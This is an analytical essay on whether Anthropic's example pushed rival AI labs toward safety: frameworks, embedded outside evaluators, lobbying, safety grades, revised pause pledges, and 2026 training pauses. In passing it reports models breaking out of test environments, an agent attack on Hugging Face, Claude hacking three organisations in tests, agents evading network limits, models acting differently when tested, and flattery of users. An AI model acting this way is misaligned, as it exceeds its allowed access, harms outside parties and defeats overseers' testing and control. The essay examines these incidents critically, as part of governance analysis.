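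OpenAI, which competed most directly with Anthropic for safety researchers, was the quickest to follow it in publishing a safety framework, though it had no fixed deadline for a full one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which competed less directly with Anthropic, waited. They had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and all three did so that month, about 17 months after Anthropic. Anthropic's example had evidently not been enough to move them.

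Anthropic may also have influenced other companies through governments. The British guide of October 2023 recommended "responsible capability scaling" among other practices, a term that closely resembles the name and central idea of Anthropic's policy. Officials would probably have asked for some safety document anyway, but Anthropic and ARC Evals had given them a model of what it should contain. On this evidence, Anthropic probably influenced the form of its rivals' frameworks more than whether they had any.

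The frameworks had some practical effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with its ChatGPT agent. The safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so they were more than publicity. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's lead, or it may have acted because its models reached a similar level of ability at about the same time.

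Labs can also lower their standards to match their rivals'. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most of the measures remain voluntary.

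### Safety research that rivals took up

Interpretability is Amodei's favourite example of Anthropic influencing its rivals, and the record partly supports him. In October 2023 Anthropic published work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In June 2024 OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-4, and the next month Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. Rivals clearly used Anthropic's results, but a group of researchers outside the big labs had published the same basic idea shortly before Anthropic did.

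The comparison also has a problem, because OpenAI was partly replacing what it had lost when it later built up its interpretability research. Chris Olah had led that work before he left to help found Anthropic. Without Anthropic, his team might have continued at OpenAI, with less competition but no interruption to the research.

In June and July 2025, the two companies also ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results for four OpenAI models and two Claude models. An AI agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude scored the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more readily than the Claude models with harmful requests, including those for drug recipes and advice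 on planning terrorist attacks. But OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

These results make it hard to see Anthropic simply as the careful lab that others learn from. Bowman and colleagues say OpenAI's tests taught them about weaknesses in Claude. They avoid precise comparisons because their tools worked best with their own models and the results depended on which 250 starting prompts they chose. The exercise is good evidence that two rivals can improve each other's testing, but it required cooperation and does not show that either company acted from fear of losing business.

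### The matched pledge on outside evaluators

A clearer case of one lab responding to another came on 12 September 2026. Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally and may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, says a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

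Both companies have since let outside evaluators in, but on different terms. Anthropic began with METR in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, using Apollo's own account, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

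| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records, and some researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
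| Publication | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What staff say | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |

METR's access comes much closer to what the two chief executives promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise"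 that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of its partners, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

Each assessment is narrow. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of finished models for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

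Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, a consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has also given only limited access to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

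Altman's quick pledge is strong evidence that Anthropic changed what OpenAI promised. It is less clear why OpenAI started its programme. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord, which it had signed on 29 September, and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the week it announced the programme, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits and the Accord would have given OpenAI good reasons to invite assessors even if Amodei had written nothing. METR had also tested models for both companies for years, so the idea was not new. Still, OpenAI could have met political pressure with an ordinary outside audit, so Anthropic's example probably helped persuade it to let assessors work on site.

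The most informative outside review so far is METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which began before the pledge. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", which Anthropic would have had little reason to volunteer. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

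ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right about the roadmap, in which case competition limits how much a lab can safely reveal about its own speed, even when it wants outsiders to look. A rival can copy the practice of inviting evaluators and give the same reason for hiding whatever the evaluators find most important.

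Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

### Lobbying for and against safety laws

A lab can also raise its rivals' standards by supporting laws that bind them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, including limits on when the state could sue before harm occurred. It then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it.

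In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks before he signed it. Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, and the law made a version of that practice compulsory for its rivals. This is probably the best example of a new lab raising its rivals' standards through regulation. But companies still write their own frameworks, so the law does not force a careless company to adopt Anthropic's safeguards.

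New York's RAISE Act provoked a more expensive dispute. Its main sponsor in the state assembly was Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version that December, and Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for it.

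OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic nonetheless funded opposite sides of the election campaign that followed. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws and chose Bores as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not represent OpenAI's official position. Still, Anthropic's support for state AI laws did not stop him from financing a campaign against them. Supporting a binding law is a bigger commitment for a lab than publishing a framework it can later revise, and rivals were slower to follow Anthropic in doing so.

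### Independent comparisons of the labs

If standards were spreading, rivals should be catching up with the new labs in independent assessments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade the companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much stronger systems. An A is worth about 4 points and a D about 1.

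| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) |

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI's gap behind Anthropic shrank from 0.81 points to 0.36 in a year, while both companies' scores improved. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but the institute changed some of its measures between editions, and a company can raise its grade partly by publishing more. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, also co-founded the institute, although he does not set the grades. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to control systems as capable as people, the danger that Anthropic's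 founders cared about most.

xAI has stayed far behind, so a founder's distrust of his rivals is clearly not enough to produce a careful company. Nor did xAI respond to Anthropic's example as much as OpenAI did.

Dubach suggests comparing how fast rivals copy new abilities with how fast they copy precautions, and thought in May 2026 that abilities were spreading faster. The dates partly support this. OpenAI followed Claude Code with Codex after two months, but took three months to follow Anthropic's safety framework, and Google DeepMind took eight. OpenAI announced its evaluators about two months after Altman's pledge, no slower than it followed Claude Code, but the programme was narrower than he had promised, whereas Codex was a full competitor.

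### Safety as marketing

Sceptics think a reputation for safety mainly helps a lab win staff, investors and customers, and so lets it build stronger models sooner. The critical essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* advises employees and applicants to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab racing to improve its models. Dubach argues that the more Anthropic threatens its rivals' revenue, the less reason they have to copy it, because they need to win the same contracts.

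Anthropic's defenders can accept that safety is good marketing, because the race to the top depends on it. Rivals have a selfish reason to match a lab's precautions only if those precautions attract staff or customers, whether or not the first lab is sincere. This is a good argument when outsiders can check the precautions. When they can't, a company that wants only the reputation will choose whatever looks impressive and costs little, and its rivals will copy that.

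Choices that go against a lab's own interests are better evidence of sincerity. Dubach's example is Amodei's refusal in November 2023 to become OpenAI's chief executive, which he considers the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to show his sincerity. The refusal is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Amodei already ran a fast-growing company and nearly all of OpenAI's staff were demanding Altman's return. The METR review was riskier for Anthropic. Two weeks before the stock-market listing, when bad publicity could have cost the company a great deal of money, it let METR publish its finding that the August risk report understated the speed-up. Anthropic also decided which evidence to withhold from investors and rivals.

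## Whether the founding promises held under competition

METR's review tested how much Anthropic would reveal about its speed. OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to limit their speed, or even to stop competing, if competition became dangerous. Both companies have since changed or set aside the promises that would have set them back most.

### How the need for money wears promises down

Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, and a lab has to raise the money before it knows how good the model will be. Investors and chip suppliers provide it because they expect future sales. Customers can switch to a better model within days, so those sales depend on releasing strong models about as often as rivals do. A lab that keeps a promise to wait puts its sales at risk, especially when a rival is close behind. Labs are also most tempted to cut precautions in a close race, so the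 public most needs them to keep the promise when doing so puts the most sales at risk.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and calls this disappointing growth. Four such quarters would bring in about $67 billion. Even the lowest reported figure for Anthropic's computing commitments, $417 billion, is more than six times that. The company can meet its commitments only if sales keep growing quickly, which is unlikely if its models fall behind.

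In the short run, Anthropic has more room to delay a release. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so the remaining cash would cover about seven years of computing at that rate. A lab this rich does not have to release a model in any particular month. OpenAI, which lost about $13.5 billion from operations in a single quarter, has much less room to wait.

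### OpenAI's Charter and its changes of structure

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in 2015, it said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power. In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would agree the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

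OpenAI's charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. No other leading lab has made such a strong promise. Keeping it would turn two hurried projects into one, led by the rival. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival meets the conditions. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and its founders left OpenAI because they did not trust the people who would make that decision. OpenAI has never announced that the conditions were met. Its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but they did so because they were looking for new leaders after removing Sam Altman.

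OpenAI's leaders can say in good faith that the condition for its promise has not been met, because it requires a rival to get close before OpenAI does. When the leading labs are a few months apart, each can believe that it is as far along as any other, so the promise would bind OpenAI only if it had clearly lost the race.

In 2018 OpenAI planned to stop competing as AGI approached. But its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards for superintelligence.

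OpenAI's structure changed in steps, partly because of investors' demands. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would mean little for an ordinary company, but the founders thought AGI might produce far more wealth than that, and they wanted the public to have most of it.

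Later investors wanted OpenAI to remove its cap on investor returns. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Half of what was then the company's largest funding round depended on changing the arrangement it had promised in 2019, which makes this the clearest case of a lab changing a promise because it needed capital.

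OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its for-profit company would take control of its own operations from the nonprofit. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose.

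The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The stake made it one of the richest charities in the world, but it now shares every gain with investors whose returns are no longer capped. It probably does better than under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if AGI proves as valuable as the founders expected, which is the case they designed the cap for.

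The nonprofit also changed its stated mission. In its tax filing for 2023, it said it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" without needing to make a financial return. In its filing for 2024, it left out both "safely" and the reference to financial return. The promise of nonprofit control has survived in a weaker form, but the promise of research free from commercial pressure has not survived. Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether any of this broke a legal duty.

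### Who can hold Anthropic to its promises

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning, so it had no nonprofit to convert. Its founders relied on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Financial Express reports that each founder who remains has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote all outside shareholders on those matters.

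According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The trust was meant to give outsiders power over the founders, but Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee, giving her a larger say in who joins the board.

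Anthropic's structure protects its founders from investors better than it holds them to their founding promises. Shareholders who dislike a delay cannot vote Amodei out, and the company's prospectus warns them that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Few listed companies have this much protection. But Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own shares whose value depends partly on the next model.

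### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic's most important promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which it pledged to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Except in extreme emergencies, the pledge applied regardless of what rivals were doing. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its requirements if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

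Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would now delay development over a catastrophic risk only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The company separated the steps it would take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

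Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. In June it warned again that a unilateral slowdown could backfire, and asked developers to agree on a way to pause together, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined government.

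The argument about rivals is a weak reason for changing course, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and made the pledge anyway. Over the next two and a half years, the pledge helped it recruit people and gain credibility with lawmakers. The argument about safeguards is better, because if nobody can yet protect a model from a hostile government, a strict pledge might have required Anthropic to stop indefinitely. Its founders may not have foreseen that.

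Critics think Anthropic removed a promise when it was about to matter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese technology article, lists quiet changes to safety commitments among nine complaints that Nathan Calvin made about Anthropic in October. Version 3.0 was not a quiet change, since Anthropic announced it and Kaplan defended it in an interview. Critics have a stronger case about earlier revisions, in which they say the company dropped a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models at the current one, and did not openly admit it.

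Anthropic's new condition applies only to a lab with a significant lead, and at most one lab can have such a lead. If every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to wait at any time, and that lab could resume as soon as a rival caught up. If three labs were a few weeks apart, the condition would restrain none of them, although that is when racing is most likely.

Anthropic has also changed what would count as a reason to stop. In 2023 it wrote that it should act as though AI safety might be extremely difficult until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". The company once needed evidence before it could assume the problem was manageable, but now it assumes so unless convinced otherwise. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment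 research, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was writing about systems that do not exist yet, so Anthropic can continue with today's models without contradicting him. But an unsolved problem would have been a stronger reason to stop under the 2023 standard.

### What the labs held back in 2026

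Both companies held back models or training several times in the year when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

| Period in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | What prompted this | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General sale of its Mythos-class models | Unfinished safeguards against hacking | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for coming products, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for the products; until 28 August for the large run |
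| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Claude's break-ins at three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents that got past its network limits | No end date announced |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Shelved; Astra 6.2 was on sale by late November |
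| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | A higher safety standard and, Amodei says, no incident | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos is the best example of a lab using its lead for safety. Anthropic first had models of this class in February and announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, but sold it only to a small group of partners working on defence against hackers. General customers had to wait until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The defenders' head start was therefore temporary, but it gave them time to repair some of their systems before attackers had comparable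 tools. Karnofsky had hoped a cautious leader would do something close to this.

Anthropic's new policy did not require it to hold Mythos back from ordinary customers, so it showed more restraint than it had promised. It dropped its pledge in the same month that it first had a model it considered too dangerous to sell. That timing looks suspicious, although a policy revision probably takes months to write. Anthropic then followed many of the limits on sales that a strict pledge would have imposed.

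But Amodei describes limits on customers, not on Anthropic's own researchers. While Anthropic was giving up sales, the share of its AI research that Claude leads grew from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, by the company's estimate. Holding back a product costs revenue and spares the public some risk, but it does not slow the development of more powerful models. A lab can even end such a delay with a larger lead in capability than it had before.

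OpenAI's restraint in August did affect training. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Harrison Dupré (2026) added in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that concerns about security and alignment were also slowing releases. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause mainly affected Astra's successors.

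Anthropic had reason for caution after it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 31 August it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down if it could coordinate a pause with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription because it was short of computing power. A lab with such a shortage loses less by pausing training, because it can use the idle chips to serve paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage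 makes it less certain that the pause was a sacrifice.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for anyone else, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU reports that researchers inside the company had raised the concerns. By 26 November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a companion model, Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Refusing to sell a model that misbehaved was responsible, but OpenAI released a successor in less than two months.

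Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run is the only pause in training in 2026 that neither company attributed to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that, during the pause, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. It also reports that Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws, and is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports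 that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off a training run "for more than a month", and listed the delay among its business risks. After the stock-market listing, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of leadership. The author still believes, reasonably, that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing makes the delay more credible but shows that it was not a response to the debate in late November.

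The post also gives a likely reason why Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track them had to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution. Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and two more models ten days before the listing.

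### Amodei's proposal to slow everyone down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. According to 凤凰网, he was warning at the time that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps. The first was the pledge on outside evaluators that Altman matched the same day. In the second, governments and industry in democratic countries would control the pace of development together. In the third, the United States would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to chips.

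His position follows from the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. If one lab cannot safely slow down alone, it should work for a rule that applies to every lab. The American government was not willing to impose one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also asking for outside limits, and had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

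If Anthropic relies on a common rule, it has to be judged partly by the rules it lobbies for. In October, a draft leaked of a federal AI safety bill that the company was supporting. Calvin and other policy researchers objected that it would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous system, 凤凰网 reports. Amodei conceded in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled some of the points better.

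Six weeks after the leak, in the second part of his essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. This position is a clear improvement on the draft as its critics described it, and their criticism may have helped bring it about. The essay also proposes required risk assessments, mandatory tests, outside evaluators, a limit on using AI to build its successors, and a ban on training or releasing models that pass certain thresholds before safety has caught up.

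OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes the irony of a leading AI lab's head complaining that AI is moving too fast. OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and wants labs to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, labs would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing.

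The company suggests setting the thresholds by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the scaling-law loss, so labs can measure it precisely. But it mostly reflects pre-training. The work that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at acting as an agent without improving its perplexity. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the kind of training that has recently worried OpenAI most.

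Neither proposal was law by early December, and Anthropic had not yet set out its own restraint in a written rule. It plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Whether a cautious leader spends its lead

The argument for founding a careful lab assumes that the lab will use its lead to take precautions. Anthropic did this with Mythos and again when it delayed pre-training, though its weakened policy required neither delay. This counts against the harshest view, that the founders' concern for safety is only marketing. Amodei was also willing to delay pre-training when Anthropic had no obvious lead. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's third quarter as having gone badly compared with OpenAI's, and Astra had impressed customers.

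The delay was still small compared with the increase in Anthropic's speed, which by METR's estimate had roughly doubled in a year. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at the doubled rate for the other 46, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far as in a year at the old rate. The real figure is probably a little higher because smaller projects continue. Anthropic gave up part of its lead for caution but put much more effort into going faster.

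OpenAI's conduct is an even bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic's founders left because they did not trust OpenAI to be careful under pressure, yet OpenAI paused important training twice in two months and shelved a nearly finished model. It did so around the launch of Astra, when it had at least as strong a claim to the lead as Anthropic. If the distrusted incumbent also stops when alarmed, replacing it as leader lowers the risk by less than the founders assumed, so the entrant can justify less extra racing in the break-even calculation.

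A defender of Anthropic can answer that OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, whereas Anthropic held Mythos back before anything had gone wrong. That difference matters a great deal if the first serious accident might be irreversible. But Anthropic's own pause in August also followed break-ins by its models. Anyone comparing the companies can also consider Calvin's view that if OpenAI had done the nine things he criticises Anthropic for, Anthropic's staff would have cited them as proof of OpenAI's recklessness.

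The defender can also argue that OpenAI paused partly because Anthropic had led staff and customers to expect caution. Anthropic's example may have had some effect, but the attack on Hugging Face and the investigations and bad publicity that followed would have given any company strong reasons to stop. OpenAI's explanation supports a less flattering view of competition. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, so the risk it takes with each pause depends on what its rivals do.

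Anthropic will face a harder test in January. WPXI reports that Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety by then. An extension would hurt the company more than the first six weeks did, particularly if OpenAI or Google had just released a stronger model.
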